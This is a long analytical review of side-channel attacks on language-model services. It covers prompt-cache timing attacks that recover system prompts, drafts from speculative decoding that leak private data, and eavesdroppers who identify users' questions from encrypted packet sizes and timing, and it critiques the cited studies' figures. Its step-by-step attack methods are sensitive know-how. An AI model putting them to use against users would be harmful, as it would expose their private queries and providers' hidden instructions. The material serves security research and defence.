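Shared caches create a leak that an attacker can exploit without access to the victim's network traffic. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is another customer of the same service. The service caches its calculations for text it has already processed and reuses them when a new request begins with the same words. The attacker guesses how someone else's prompt begins, sends that guess, and measures how long the first token of the reply takes to arrive. A faster reply suggests that the guess was right, and the attacker then guesses the next word.

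Song and colleagues used this to recover system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. On a local network, they needed about 111 queries for each token they recovered. They recovered mostly fragments, averaging fewer than 12 tokens even for the more successful half of their 200 targets. A related cache reuses old answers for new questions with a similar meaning, so an attacker can learn what another user has been asking about. Both versions reveal the prompt through work done before the first token of the answer appears, whereas the speculation trace builds up only afterwards.

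Speculative decoding itself causes a different leak when the small model runs on the user's device. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the small model reads a private document and drafts an answer, while the large model in the cloud is given the question but not the document. In its example, a user asks whether a $5,000 transfer is possible. The small model has read the bank statement and drafts a reply that includes the balance. The large model rejects the draft and replies that the answer depends on the balance. The user sees nothing private in the final reply, but the cloud provider has already received the balance in the draft.

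Yuan and colleagues hid a six-digit code in documents and asked for it in 48 sessions. The code never appeared in an answer, but in five sessions all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts. Five is a minimum because they did not count partial codes. When the user's device does the drafting, the provider can read the rejected words, and encrypting the connection does not prevent this because the provider is the intended recipient. If the provider does the drafting instead, rejected tokens stay in its data centre, and a network eavesdropper can learn only how many guesses were accepted.

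### Reading the lengths of the words

The leak that Weiss and colleagues discovered is the hardest to separate from speculation. If each message adds one token, the size of the message gives the number of characters in that token. An eavesdropper who records an answer therefore gets a list of lengths such as 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, and can try to work out which words would fit. The attack works whether or not the service guesses ahead.

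Many sentences fit any given list of token lengths. Weiss and colleagues narrowed the choice by training a language model on more than half a million GPT-4 answers, so that it learned the phrases the assistant uses most often. They cut the list into segments of roughly a sentence, treating one-character tokens as likely punctuation. One model reconstructed the opening segment, and another reconstructed the rest in order, using each segment as context for the next.

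On the opening segment of responses, the attack reportedly reconstructed 27 per cent with high accuracy and inferred the topic of 53 per cent. Averaged over entire responses, the rates were about 9 per cent for accurate reconstruction and 38 per cent for the topic.

The standard for counting a topic as inferred was also fairly generous. Weiss and colleagues required a similarity score above 0.5, a level at which most survey participants thought the reconstruction gave away the content. One reconstruction that passed was about alcohol harming sleep patterns, when the real sentence was about liver function. An eavesdropper would have learned that the conversation was about alcohol but got the medical concern wrong.

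Merging tokens weakens this attack. OpenAI's API for GPT-4 sent tokens in pairs, and the attack succeeded on only 17.7 per cent of opening segments there. Speculative decoding with one packet per iteration also merges tokens, so it hides some individual token lengths but reveals something about how many guesses were correct.

### A test with tokens of equal size

Wei and colleagues' original results may have depended heavily on token lengths, since their packet sizes reflected both the number of tokens and the length of each. To separate the two, they repeated the attack with every token padded to the same size. If each token in the Zolvane example took up 16 bytes, "Zolvane" and "at" would each be sent in a 116-byte packet, and the five-token burst in a 180-byte packet. An eavesdropper could then work out the exact token count from a packet's size, but nothing else about the text.

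The table compares this test with the attack on unpadded packets. The unpadded results are for two sets of 50 medical questions, one varied and one in which every question asks for the symptoms of a condition. For the padded test, Wei and colleagues give approximate figures that cover both sets. Random guessing would score 2 per cent.

| Method | Temperature | Unpadded, varied questions | Unpadded, symptom questions | Equal-sized tokens |
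|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead decoding | 0.3 | 91.6% | 90.8% | 40–50% |
| Lookahead decoding | 1.0 | 61.2% | 60.4% | about 20% |
| BiLD | 0.3 | 74.4% | 95.2% | about 80% |
| BiLD | 1.0 | 34.8% | 63.6% | about 30% |

The token counts alone are enough to identify many of the questions. Even the lowest result, 20 per cent, is ten times better than chance. A service that stopped Weiss and colleagues' attack by making all its tokens the same size would therefore still be exposed to this one.

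Relying on the counts alone reduces the attack's accuracy more for lookahead decoding than for BiLD. With lookahead decoding, the attack keeps about half of its unpadded accuracy at temperature 0.3 and about a third at temperature 1.0. With BiLD at temperature 0.3, its accuracy is 80 per cent, which is no worse than the unpadded result for the varied questions and about 15 points below the unpadded result for the symptom questions. At temperature 1.0, it keeps most of its accuracy on the varied questions but only about half on the symptom questions.

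The difference is probably because most lookahead iterations yield a single token. Without padding, the packets from these iterations still vary in size with the words they carry. Padding makes them the same size, so the attacker can use only the occasional multi-token bursts. BiLD's token counts have a wider range, which makes them more distinctive.

The guesses and the word lengths both depend on the wording of the answer, so an attacker can learn some of the same information from either. These fractions therefore don't cleanly separate their contributions. Measuring what the lengths contribute would require the opposite test, with speculative decoding switched off and each token in its own packet. The accuracies from the two tests could easily add up to more than the accuracy without padding.

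A high temperature also reduces accuracy more when the attack relies on the counts alone. As the temperature rises from 0.3 to 1.0, the attack on lookahead decoding keeps about two-thirds of its accuracy with unpadded packets but less than half with equal-sized tokens. This is probably because an early change in wording shifts later iteration boundaries, even where the text stays the same.

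## Identifying a question from its token counts

An eavesdropper who can detect the guesses in encrypted traffic can use them to identify a question only if that question produces a similar trace each time and other questions produce different ones.

Wei and colleagues first looked for both properties in lookahead decoding. At temperature 0.3, they asked twice what narcissistic personality disorder is, and twice what the symptoms of cancer are. The two traces for each question had similar patterns of high and low counts, but the patterns differed between questions.

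### Measuring how alike two traces are

Wei and colleagues then calculated the cosine similarity between traces from 50 medical questions. This measure multiplies two traces position by position, adds up the products, and scales the total so that identical traces score 1:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Traces of the same question scored between 0.9 and 1, and traces of different questions scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

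Suppose a question gives the trace (3, 1, 1, 3, 1), and asking it again gives (3, 1, 1, 2, 1). The products of their matching entries add up to 18. Dividing by the scaling factor, √21 × √16 or about 18.3, gives a similarity of 0.98. A different question gives (1, 1, 3, 1, 3). Its products with the first trace add up to 13 and the scaling factor is 21, so the similarity is 0.62.

The measure compares counts position by position, so a small shift can greatly lower the score. If the repeat had started with one extra single-token iteration, its first five counts would have been (1, 3, 1, 1, 3). This sequence scores 0.62 against the original, the same as the unrelated question, even though the pattern has only moved by one position. Scores above 0.9 therefore suggest that repeated runs stayed aligned for most of the answer.

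The scores for different questions also need careful interpretation, because every iteration yields at least one token and so even unrelated traces never score close to zero. In lookahead decoding, roughly one iteration in three has a useful guess. If each of those yielded three tokens and the rest yielded one, two unrelated traces of equal length would score about 0.76 on average.

Differences in answer length can lower the score. If the software pads the shorter trace with zeros, the average falls to about 0.54 when one answer is half as long as the other, and to about 0.38 when it is a quarter as long. Some of the separation between questions may therefore come from answer length, a cue that Carlini and Nasr removed from their basic test.

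Even without that cue, two long traces rarely match by chance. An earlier attack on text prediction relied on the same principle, according to a reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020). It recorded how many candidate tokens the model had after each word, and the list of counts was unique to a text if the text was long enough.

A rough calculation shows how quickly speculation traces become distinguishable. If each lookahead iteration is recorded only as a hit or a miss, and one in three is a hit, two unrelated traces agree at a given position with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)², or 5/9. The probability that they agree at all of 50 positions is below one in a trillion. Real iterations are not independent, but the margin is so large that unrelated traces should still rarely match.

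Repeatability is harder to achieve in this attack because it has to recognise a question whose answer may differ each time, whereas the earlier attack recognised a particular text. A classifier has to find patterns in the token counts that persist across different answers.

### The test on a medical chatbot

The attacker in Wei and colleagues' main experiments is a passive eavesdropper who can also use the chatbot as an ordinary customer. The attack has two stages:

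1. The attacker sends the chatbot each question on a list several times, records the packet sizes of every answer, and trains a classifier to match traces to questions.
2. The attacker records the encrypted answer to someone else's question, and the classifier picks the likeliest question from the list.

The list held 50 questions from MedAlpaca, a collection of medical questions and answers. Examples include what causes a stroke, who is at highest risk of AIDS, and when someone with hives should seek urgent care. In Experiment 1, the victim asked one of these questions in the exact words the attacker used for training.

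Each question on the list concerns a different condition, so the classifier can succeed by recognising the condition alone. It never has to tell a question about the causes of a stroke from one about its symptoms, for instance. A few pairs are close, such as the questions about when to seek urgent care for depression and for adolescent depression.

Wei and colleagues collected 5 to 30 training traces per question, or 250 to 1,500 in all. They tested the classifier on another 250 traces, five per question. These local tests covered lookahead decoding, REST and BiLD.

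The classifier was a random forest of 150 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each tree applies up to 15 yes-or-no tests in sequence, such as whether the seventh packet is larger than 110 bytes, and then predicts which question was asked. The forest combines these predictions, so it can identify a question from a few distinctive packets even if the rest of the trace varies.

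### Accuracy when the attacker knows the exact questions

With 30 training traces per question, the classifier achieved the following accuracy in Experiment 1. Random guessing would score 2 per cent.

| Method | Temperature 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Lookahead decoding | 91.6% | 85.6% | 68% | 61.2% |
| BiLD | 74.4% | 59.2% | 52% | 34.8% |

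Raising the temperature made the answers less repeatable, which reduced the classifier's accuracy by a third on lookahead decoding and by more than half on BiLD. Its accuracy hardly changed on REST, where it still identified 249 of the 250 questions at the highest temperature.

The number of training traces mattered most for BiLD. At temperature 0.8, the attack's accuracy against BiLD was 28.4 per cent with five traces per question, 49.2 per cent with 20 and 52 per cent with 30. Going from 20 to 30 traces raised accuracy against lookahead decoding from 65.6 to 68 per cent. Accuracy against REST was already 100 per cent with 20. For all three, the last ten traces per question changed the number of test traces identified correctly by at most seven out of 250, which could easily be chance.

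### Why REST scores so high

Wei and colleagues attribute REST's results to its guesses being correct more often than those of the other two methods. They argue that this makes its token counts and packet sizes vary more from question to question, which would leave a strong enough signal to identify the question even when high temperatures change the wording.

Independent evidence indicates that guesses copied from existing text produce uneven traces. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) compared n-gram copying, which reuses earlier text, with EAGLE and EAGLE-3. The standard deviation of the number of accepted tokens was two to five times as high with n-gram copying as with the other two. Most n-gram requests had short runs of accepted tokens, but a few had bursts of more than 15, typically where code repeated a name or a template. EAGLE's runs mostly stayed between two and four tokens. REST copies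 from a datastore instead of the current text and yields at most 11 tokens per iteration, but its guesses also depend on finding an exact match.

However, Wei and colleagues' test with equal-sized tokens contradicts their explanation. In that test, packet size reveals only the token count, so REST should have stayed in first place if its counts were unusually distinctive. Instead, it came last at every temperature. The table gives the results for the Experiment 1 questions.

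| Method | Temperature 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | 24% | 17.2% | 10.8% | 8.4% |
| Lookahead decoding | 51.6% | 38% | 27.6% | 22.8% |
| BiLD | 67.6% | 43.2% | 30.4% | 22.8% |

Wei and colleagues round these figures and report the varied and symptom questions together. For BiLD at temperature 0.3, they give about 80 per cent, where the exact figures are 67.6 per cent on the varied questions and 82.4 per cent on the symptom questions. For lookahead decoding at temperature 1.0, they give "around 20 per cent", where the exact figures are 22.8 per cent on the varied questions and 11.2 per cent on the symptom questions.

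At temperature 0.3, an attack that uses only token counts keeps about nine-tenths of its accuracy against BiLD, a little over half against lookahead decoding, and a quarter against REST. The attack's near-perfect accuracy against REST must therefore depend heavily on character lengths, which an eavesdropper could also read from a service that does not use speculative decoding. *NetEcho* (2025), a study of eavesdropping on streamed answers, also distinguishes the number of tokens in each packet from the number of characters. When a packet contains several tokens, the eavesdropper can recover only their combined character length.

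It is still unclear why the packet lengths from REST identify the question even at a high temperature. Answers to the same question may tend to open in a similar way. An answer about scarlet fever will probably name the disease early, however random the later wording is, and the random forest needs only a few reliable packets. But answers produced with lookahead decoding and BiLD should have the same advantage, and the attack on those methods became much less accurate as the temperature rose. Replaying one fixed set of answers through all three methods would show how much of the attack's higher accuracy on REST comes from REST's guesses and how much from the text it happened to produce.

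Under REST, the token counts alone were still enough to identify the question in 21 of the 250 test traces at temperature 1.0, compared with about five expected from random guessing. But the best evidence that speculative decoding itself reveals the question comes from BiLD and lookahead decoding at low temperatures.

### The choice of classifier

The attack's accuracy depends on the classifier as well as on how much information leaks. Wei and colleagues compared the random forest with two alternatives on the Experiment 1 questions, again with 30 training traces each. The ranges cover temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0.

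| Classifier | Lookahead decoding | REST | BiLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61–92% | 99–100% | 34–74% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 13–54% | 79–96% | 14–51% |
| Convolutional neural network | 10–22% | 52–80% | 5–12% |

The Gaussian mixture model summarises each question's traces by their average and spread, then picks the question under which the new trace is most probable. Carlini and Nasr reached up to 100 per cent accuracy with this kind of model, but Wei and colleagues point out that the earlier task had only two classes.

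With 50 questions and 30 traces of each, the model has little data to estimate the spread. If a trace has 100 iterations and the model tracks how every pair varies together, it must estimate 5,050 numbers per question for the spread alone. A random forest avoids this problem because each tree uses only a few packets at a time.

The neural network, which had three convolutional layers to detect short patterns anywhere in the trace, did worst. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, which let the network memorise individual traces instead of learning what they had in common. An attacker who collected thousands of traces per question might get a different ranking.

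A low score is therefore weak reassurance for a provider. On lookahead decoding, a researcher who tried only the neural network would have reported at most 22 per cent accuracy and missed a leak that let a standard random forest identify the question more than 90 per cent of the time.

### More questions and a different subject

A longer list gives the classifier more chances to confuse one question with another. Wei and colleagues varied the list's length from 5 to 50 questions at temperature 0.8, with 30 training traces per question. The table shows four of the ten lengths they tried.

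| Questions on the list | Random guessing | Lookahead decoding | REST | BiLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 92% | 100% | 48% |
| 10 | 10% | 86% | 100% | 40% |
| 25 | 4% | 76.8% | 100% | 45.6% |
| 50 | 2% | 68% | 99.6% | 52% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the attack is relatively robust to longer lists. They report that accuracy for lookahead decoding drops by about 7 per cent when the list doubles from 25 to 50 questions, but their figures show a drop of 8.8 percentage points, and of 24 points over the full range of list lengths. Accuracy stayed at about 74 per cent between 30 and 45 questions, then fell again at 50.

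BiLD's flat results are harder to interpret. Longer lists should make the task harder, so BiLD should have done much better with five questions than with 50. The small tests explain part of this. Each question has five test traces, so a list of five questions gives only 25. BiLD got 12 of them right, or 48 per cent, with a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction. The first few questions may also have been unusually hard to tell apart, so that the later, easier ones raised the average.

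The same accuracy is also further above chance when the list of possible questions is longer. Identifying about half the questions correctly is 2.4 times as good as chance with a list of five and 26 times as good with a list of 50.

Wei and colleagues also measured how many training traces the attacker needed to get within a tenth of the full accuracy. With 50 questions, the attacker needed 4 traces per question for REST (200 in total), 9 for lookahead decoding (450) and 19 for BiLD (950). An ordinary customer could request that many answers with a short script. For lookahead decoding, the number of traces per question tripled as the number of questions grew from 5 to 50. For REST and BiLD, it varied without a clear trend.

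Wei and colleagues tested whether the attack depends on medical vocabulary by repeating it on an insurance chatbot. They asked ChatGPT for 50 common questions about health, car and home insurance. An attacker who recognised one of these questions could learn that a person owns a car or a house, or is worried about their health.

At temperatures between 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy ranged from 97.2 to 100 per cent for REST, from 37.6 to 91.6 per cent for BiLD, and from 17.2 to 59.2 per cent for lookahead decoding. Accuracy for BiLD was higher than on the varied medical questions, while accuracy for REST was about the same.

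The attack was much less accurate against lookahead decoding, where its best result on the insurance questions was below its worst in Experiment 1. Wei and colleagues say that the attack can generalise to other domains, and even 17.2 per cent is more than eight times the accuracy of random guessing. But an operator could not predict the risk for one chatbot from tests on another. The insurance questions may have had more similar answers, or less repeatable ones, and the accuracy figures are not enough to tell which.

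### How precise the figures are

With 250 independent test traces, the standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/250), and the usual 95 per cent margin is about twice that. At temperature 0.3, the margin is 3.4 points for lookahead decoding, which has an accuracy of 91.6 per cent, and 5.4 points for BiLD, which has an accuracy of 74.4 per cent. A perfect score on 250 traces, such as REST's, is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 98.8 per cent.

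But the traces are not fully independent, because each question supplies five of them. The classifier will probably recognise all five runs if an answer about mumps has a distinctive trace, and it may get most runs wrong for two questions whose answers look alike. In the extreme case where all five runs always succeed or fail together, the test has only 50 independent results. The margins then grow to about 8 points for lookahead decoding and 12 for BiLD, and REST's perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 94 per cent.

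The right margin lies between these extremes and depends on what the accuracy figure is used for. The first set of margins is, if anything, too wide for predicting accuracy on another run of the same 50 questions. The second, wider set is safer for predicting accuracy on 50 other medical questions, because the grouping matters there. Neither set allows for a change of subject, which made far more difference to lookahead decoding than any sampling error.

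### How the headline claim changed

The current abstract of *When Speculation Spills Secrets* reports accuracy at temperature 0.3 of 100 per cent for REST, 95.2 per cent for BiLD, 91.6 per cent for lookahead decoding and 77.6 per cent for EAGLE.

These figures come from different experiments. The results for REST and lookahead decoding match Experiment 1. BiLD's 95.2 per cent comes from Experiment 2, in which every question asks for the symptoms of a condition. In Experiment 1, BiLD scored 74.4 per cent, which the comparison of classifiers confirms with a range of 34 to 74 per cent. The abstract's figures for temperature 1.0 also mix the experiments, giving BiLD 63.6 per cent instead of 34.8.

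On the varied questions, BiLD misses the 75 per cent threshold, but two more correctly identified traces out of 250 would have put it above, so the miss means little. The gap of almost 21 points between BiLD's two results matters more, because it is about three standard errors even if each question counts as only one independent result. Wei and colleagues state that the structure of the questions does not influence the attack's success as long as the answers differ. This fits the results for REST and lookahead decoding, which barely change between the two experiments, but not those for BiLD.

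An earlier version of the paper covered only the three local methods and claimed accuracy of over 90 per cent. That claim already relied on the Experiment 2 result for BiLD. The later figure is lower only because Wei and colleagues added EAGLE, whose accuracy of 77.6 per cent became the new minimum.

In February 2026, the widely read security blog Schneier on Security quoted the new abstract, with its revised claim, in the post *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. In both versions of the paper, all the results above 90 per cent came from research prototypes. Wei and colleagues tested EAGLE on vLLM, where their best result was 77.6 per cent.

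## Packet timing and packet size as signals over a real network

The vLLM result is also the only one that Wei and colleagues measured over a long-distance network. They used it to argue that packet size is a much more reliable signal than packet timing, which Carlini and Nasr had exploited in October 2024. Size did far better than timing in the experiment, but the attacker needed timing to measure size, and the earlier timing attacks had mostly involved an easier task.

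### Telling two prompts apart by timing

Carlini and Nasr define the attack as a guessing game about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a conversation concerns medical advice or whether the user sent one particular sentence. The user flips a coin to decide whether to send a message for which the answer is yes. The model streams its reply as tokens m_1 to m_n, which arrive at times t_1 to t_n. They assume perfect encryption, so the attacker sees only the times. The attack works if the attacker guesses the answer correctly more than half the time.

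Under this definition, even a consistent accuracy of 51 per cent counts as a leak. The attacker can send the same service a limited number of queries beforehand but can't look inside the model.

The simplest test used two prompts, one asking for the first 50 numbers in order and the other for 50 random numbers. The attack had three steps:

1. The attacker sends each prompt about 100 times and records the delays between packets.
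2. The attacker fits a Gaussian mixture model to the delays for each prompt.
3. The attacker records the delays in the victim's answer and picks the prompt whose mixture model fits them better.

Carlini and Nasr ran the model on FastChat, a popular program for serving language models, and placed the victim on a separate cloud machine. They captured the encrypted traffic between the two. The attack was right nearly 100 per cent of the time for every speed-up method they tested.

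The two prompts suit the attack unusually well. A small draft model can continue 1, 2, 3 almost perfectly, but nothing can reliably predict a random number, so most of the draft model's guesses succeed in the counting answer and many fail in the random-number answer.

The paper is inconsistent about which five methods it tested. Its overview marks five as having public code that the researchers attacked:

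- speculative decoding with a small draft model
- SpecInfer, which checks a tree of guesses from several small models
- Medusa, which adds extra prediction layers to the target model
- lookahead decoding
- consistency language models, which are trained to settle several tokens at once

The description of the experiment gives a different list that omits lookahead decoding, so the paper is weak evidence about that method in particular.

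In a more realistic test, simulated users asked for either medical advice or help with programming. ChatGPT wrote their replies, up to eight per conversation. The attacker trained on one set of conversations and was tested on another. By the end of the conversations, accuracy ranged from 89.5 to 99.8 per cent, depending on the method.

Longer conversations helped the attacker because every answer gave another observation of the same topic. If an attacker could identify the topic from a single answer 70 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, a majority vote over nine answers would be correct about 90 per cent of the time.

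Medical advice and code are also easy to separate by average speed, since a draft model usually guesses more tokens correctly in code. The test therefore does not show that timing can distinguish two medical questions. Carlini and Nasr warn against ranking the methods by these results, because some methods needed specially trained models and the underlying models differed.

### Timing on the commercial services of 2024

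Timing attacks on ordinary software often depend on differences of a few microseconds, which are hard to measure over the internet. Language models are much slower. Carlini and Nasr point out that one token can take a fraction of a second, so a difference in speed is large enough to measure over a network.

The first experiment tested whether OpenAI's models answered some prompts faster than others. An easy prompt asked the model to count from 1 to 100, and a hard one asked for a program to check whether a number is prime. The experiment measured how long each model took to return its first 100 tokens.

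The June 2023 release of GPT-4 was equally fast on easy and hard prompts. The preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 and January 2024 were about 10 per cent faster on easy prompts, and the official GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 was twice as fast on them. The timing attack also became more accurate with each of the three GPT-4 releases compared.

Speculative decoding could produce a difference of this size. With four draft tokens, raising the acceptance rate from 0.5 to 0.87 doubles the average number of tokens per iteration. Both rates are within the range that Leviathan and colleagues measured.

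Techniques other than speculative decoding could also make timing depend on content. Carlini and Nasr list one called mixture of depths, which trains a model to skip some of its layers when a token needs less computation. This speeds up easy text without guessing tokens ahead. A service could also combine several techniques, or change how it groups tokens before sending them. Carlini and Nasr leave the cause open. Their results on closed services are evidence that timing depended on content, but not that speculative decoding was responsible.

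For the attack itself, they returned to the two number prompts. They collected 250 answers to each from GPT-3.5 for training and tested the attack on another 500. The attack was right 94.7 per cent of the time, even though GPT-3.5 was the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models they tested. An attacker who decided only in the clearest cases could label more than half of the answers without a mistake.

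The two answers arrived in a similar rhythm for about the first 50 tokens. The answer with random numbers then continued as before, but in the answer with sequential numbers, each delayed token was now followed by two very fast ones. This pattern would appear if each iteration yielded three tokens and the server sent them separately, or if the server held tokens back and released them three at a time.

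### Claude's merged packets

The same attack was initially only 60 per cent accurate on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Claude's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so the tenth packet, for example, could hold different words when the same answer was repeated.

Merging tokens spoils the comparison. Suppose five tokens are ready at 0, 20, 40, 100 and 120 milliseconds. If the server sends each one separately, the delays are 20, 20, 60 and 20 milliseconds. If it merges the second and third tokens and sends them at 40 milliseconds, the delays are 40, 60 and 20. The long pause comes before the fourth token in both cases, but it moves from third to second in the list of delays.

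Carlini and Nasr solved this problem by using packet size. Claude's server wrapped each token in about 150 bytes of formatting, so packets with one, two or three tokens had clearly different sizes. They fitted a bell curve to each cluster of sizes and assigned every packet to the curve that matched it best, which gave them the number of tokens in each packet. Using these counts to line up the delays by token raised accuracy from 60 to 100 per cent.

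This attack goes beyond Carlini and Nasr's formal definition, in which the attacker sees only arrival times. The improvement came from combining packet timing with packet size. They did not report how well size would have worked alone, or establish why Claude merged tokens. If each packet held the tokens of one iteration, the sizes would have been a speculation trace, but a server can merge tokens for unrelated reasons. *NetEcho* reports that commercial APIs were still packing varying numbers of tokens into each packet in 2025.

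### The ChatGPT website

Most people use a chatbot through a website or an app, which adds more software between the model and the user. Carlini and Nasr therefore automated a browser and repeated the attack on ChatGPT's website. They tried to tell medical questions from programming questions, using 40 questions asked 20 times each. They also tried to identify which of ten languages a three-paragraph story was in, using 300 stories per language.

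The experiment used only the first 400 packets of each answer, so that the answer's total length could not identify it. The Gaussian mixture model that had worked on the API was right less than 30 per cent of the time. A small convolutional neural network replaced it, using packet sizes as well as delays.

| Task on the ChatGPT website | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical or programming question | 79% | 82% | 50% |
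| Language of the story | 49% | 48% | 10% |

German, Russian and Chinese were especially easy to recognise. Token length differs between languages, so packet size could have revealed some of them even without speculative decoding. In the topic experiment, each question was repeated 20 times. If the same questions appeared in both the training and test data, the classifier could have learned to recognise individual questions instead of topics.

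The website results therefore show that a real service leaked information through its traffic, but not how much of it came from timing.

### How long a timing signature lasts

An attacker's recordings are useful only while the service keeps behaving the same way. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack on one day's traffic and tested it on four models over the following month.

Accuracy on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet stayed high throughout. On GPT-3.5 Turbo it stayed high until about the end of the month, then suddenly dropped to random guessing, which suggests that OpenAI had changed how it served the model. On GPT-4 Turbo it declined gradually. Carlini and Nasr suggest that OpenAI may have been adjusting its systems daily, or that the number of people using the model had changed.

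An attacker can adapt to changes in the service by retraining. The GPT-3.5 attack needed only 500 queries, few enough to repeat every week. But the attacker has to collect the new traces while the service still behaves as it did when the victim used it. Someone who stored encrypted traffic for a year before analysing it might no longer be able to collect matching traces.

Packet-size fingerprints could also become outdated, for instance when a company retrains its draft model or changes the number of draft tokens. Wei and colleagues do not report testing their attack over time.

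### The test of EAGLE over 1,500 miles

Wei and colleagues compared the two signals on a system they controlled. They ran Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as the target model and EAGLE as the drafting method, on a vLLM server in the cloud. The client was on a university network more than 1,500 miles away. They captured the encrypted packets with Wireshark, a tool for recording network traffic.

The task was the same as in Experiment 1, with 50 varied medical questions and 30 training traces for each. Random guessing would score 2 per cent.

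| Signal | Temperature 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet size | 77.6% | 65.6% | 44.8% | 24.0% |
| Packet timing | 14.4% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Packet timing, simulated heavy load | 6.4% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

Packet size was about five times as accurate as timing at both the lowest and the highest temperature. Sampling error cannot explain a gap this large. If the test again used 250 traces, the attack identified 194 of them from packet size and 36 from timing at temperature 0.3.

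The timing attack was still well above chance at that temperature, since random guessing would get about five traces right. At temperature 1.0 it identified 12, a much weaker result given that the traces come in groups of five from the same question. Under the simulated load, it identified six traces at temperature 0.8 and seven at 1.0, about what guessing would achieve.

Wei and colleagues' best fingerprinting accuracy on vLLM was 77.6 per cent, on one server that they had modified. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* overstates this as over 90 per cent across production vLLM deployments, and the conclusion of Wei and colleagues' own paper also gives the figure as over 90 per cent for remote vLLM servers.

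### The size trace depended on timing

Wei and colleagues made the server send each token in its own packet to reproduce the conditions of the earlier timing attack. They therefore had to merge packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other to recover the size of an iteration.

This makes the size trace vulnerable to some of the same network delays as the timing trace. Suppose a server completes an iteration every 80 milliseconds, three consecutive iterations yield three, one and two tokens, and each token travels in its own 108-byte packet. The packets arrive at 0, 1, 2, 80, 160 and 161 milliseconds. Merging the packets that arrive within a few milliseconds of each other gives sizes of 324, 108 and 216 bytes, which match the token counts.

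Now suppose the network delays the third packet by 60 milliseconds, so it arrives at 62. That is too late to join the first group but close enough to the fourth packet to merge with it. The sizes become 216, 216 and 216 bytes, and the pattern disappears.

A server that sends each iteration in one packet does not have this weakness, because congestion can delay the packet but does not change the amount of data inside it. The attacker can therefore ignore arrival times. Wei and colleagues argue that size is independent of network conditions, which is sound for such a server, but they tested that format only on local machines. Their long-distance test used the format in which size and timing are hardest to separate.

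Another difficulty is that the 55-millisecond merging window could easily be longer than one iteration. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, which an A100 can read from memory in roughly 10 milliseconds. Drafting and software overhead add to that, but Wei and colleagues don't report the actual iteration time.

If several iterations fell within each window, the merged sizes measured how much text the server produced every 55 milliseconds. That rate would still depend on how many guesses succeeded and could still identify a question, but it would combine size with timing, so a slower server would change it.

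### Why timing may have done so badly

The comparison also leaves out counting the packets that arrive close together, an obvious way to use timing. In the example above, an attacker who could see only arrival times would find a group of three packets, then one, then two. These counts are the exact number of tokens in each iteration.

The 77.6 per cent result can therefore be read in two ways. If the gaps between iterations were clear enough to group the packets correctly, timing alone contained the full speculation trace, and an attack that grouped packets before classifying them should have done far better than one that used raw delays. In the local tests with equal-sized tokens at the same temperature, counts alone identified about 80 per cent of the questions for BiLD and 40 to 50 per cent for lookahead decoding, by Wei and colleagues' rounded figures.

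If the gaps were not clear, the groups would often have been wrong, and much of the size attack's accuracy must have come from something other than the number of tokens per iteration, such as word lengths or the overall speed of the answer.

Two more tests would help decide between these explanations. One would give the classifier only the number of packets in each 55-millisecond group, not their sizes. The other would repeat the size attack with EAGLE switched off. Wei and colleagues report neither test for the remote server, and their test with equal-sized tokens covered only the three local methods.

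The 14.4 per cent figure is therefore best read as the accuracy of one timing attack on one server. A better attack might extract more information from the same recordings.

### Simulated load

Timing attacks work less well on busy servers because other customers' requests slow down the victim's answer. Wei and colleagues simulated this by assuming a log-normal distribution for the time per iteration, in which most delays are moderate and a few are very long. Under this assumption, the attack's accuracy at temperature 0.3 fell from 14.4 to 6.4 per cent.

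The researchers did not remeasure the packet-size attack with the server under load. Their table repeats the no-load figures because, they reason, load does not affect packet size. The load and no-load figures are identical at all four temperatures, which would be extremely unlikely if the load figures came from a new set of answers.

The assumption is reasonable if each iteration already took longer than 55 milliseconds, because a slower server would only widen the gaps between iterations, and the groups would be as easy to separate as before. But if the window had been combining several iterations, each group would contain fewer of them on a slower server, and every size in the trace would change.

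Load can also change the guesses. Abramovich and colleagues found that large batches favour shorter drafts. If an operator shortened the drafts at busy times, traces recorded at night might not match those recorded in the afternoon. Sharing a batch with other requests can cause the tiny numerical differences that make repeated answers diverge. *Speculative Decoding* criticises earlier studies of the technique's speed for using research prototypes and unrealistically small batches, and the same criticism applies to the evidence on fingerprinting.

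A timing attacker can also correct for some of the load. *Time Will Tell*, by Zhang and colleagues, presents an attack that infers a translation's language from response time. The attacker sends their own request every minute to measure the service's speed, then adjusts the victim's times using the median of the last five measurements, which filters out brief spikes. Wei and colleagues cite this work as evidence that load disturbs timing, but they do not describe a similar correction for their own timing attack.

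Such a correction works best when the whole service slows down for several minutes. It can't undo delays that vary randomly from one iteration to the next, like those in the log-normal simulation. A real busy period would probably include both kinds of delay, so the simulation may overstate how much delays hinder an attacker who keeps checking the service's speed.

### Two prompts compared with fifty

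The near-perfect results of the earlier timing attacks are compatible with 14.4 per cent because Carlini and Nasr mostly asked their classifier to choose between two prompts or two topics. Their passive attacks involved more than two options only when identifying one of ten languages on the ChatGPT website, where they also used packet sizes. They distinguished many more prompts in a separate attack, but there the attacker could add text to the victim's prompt.

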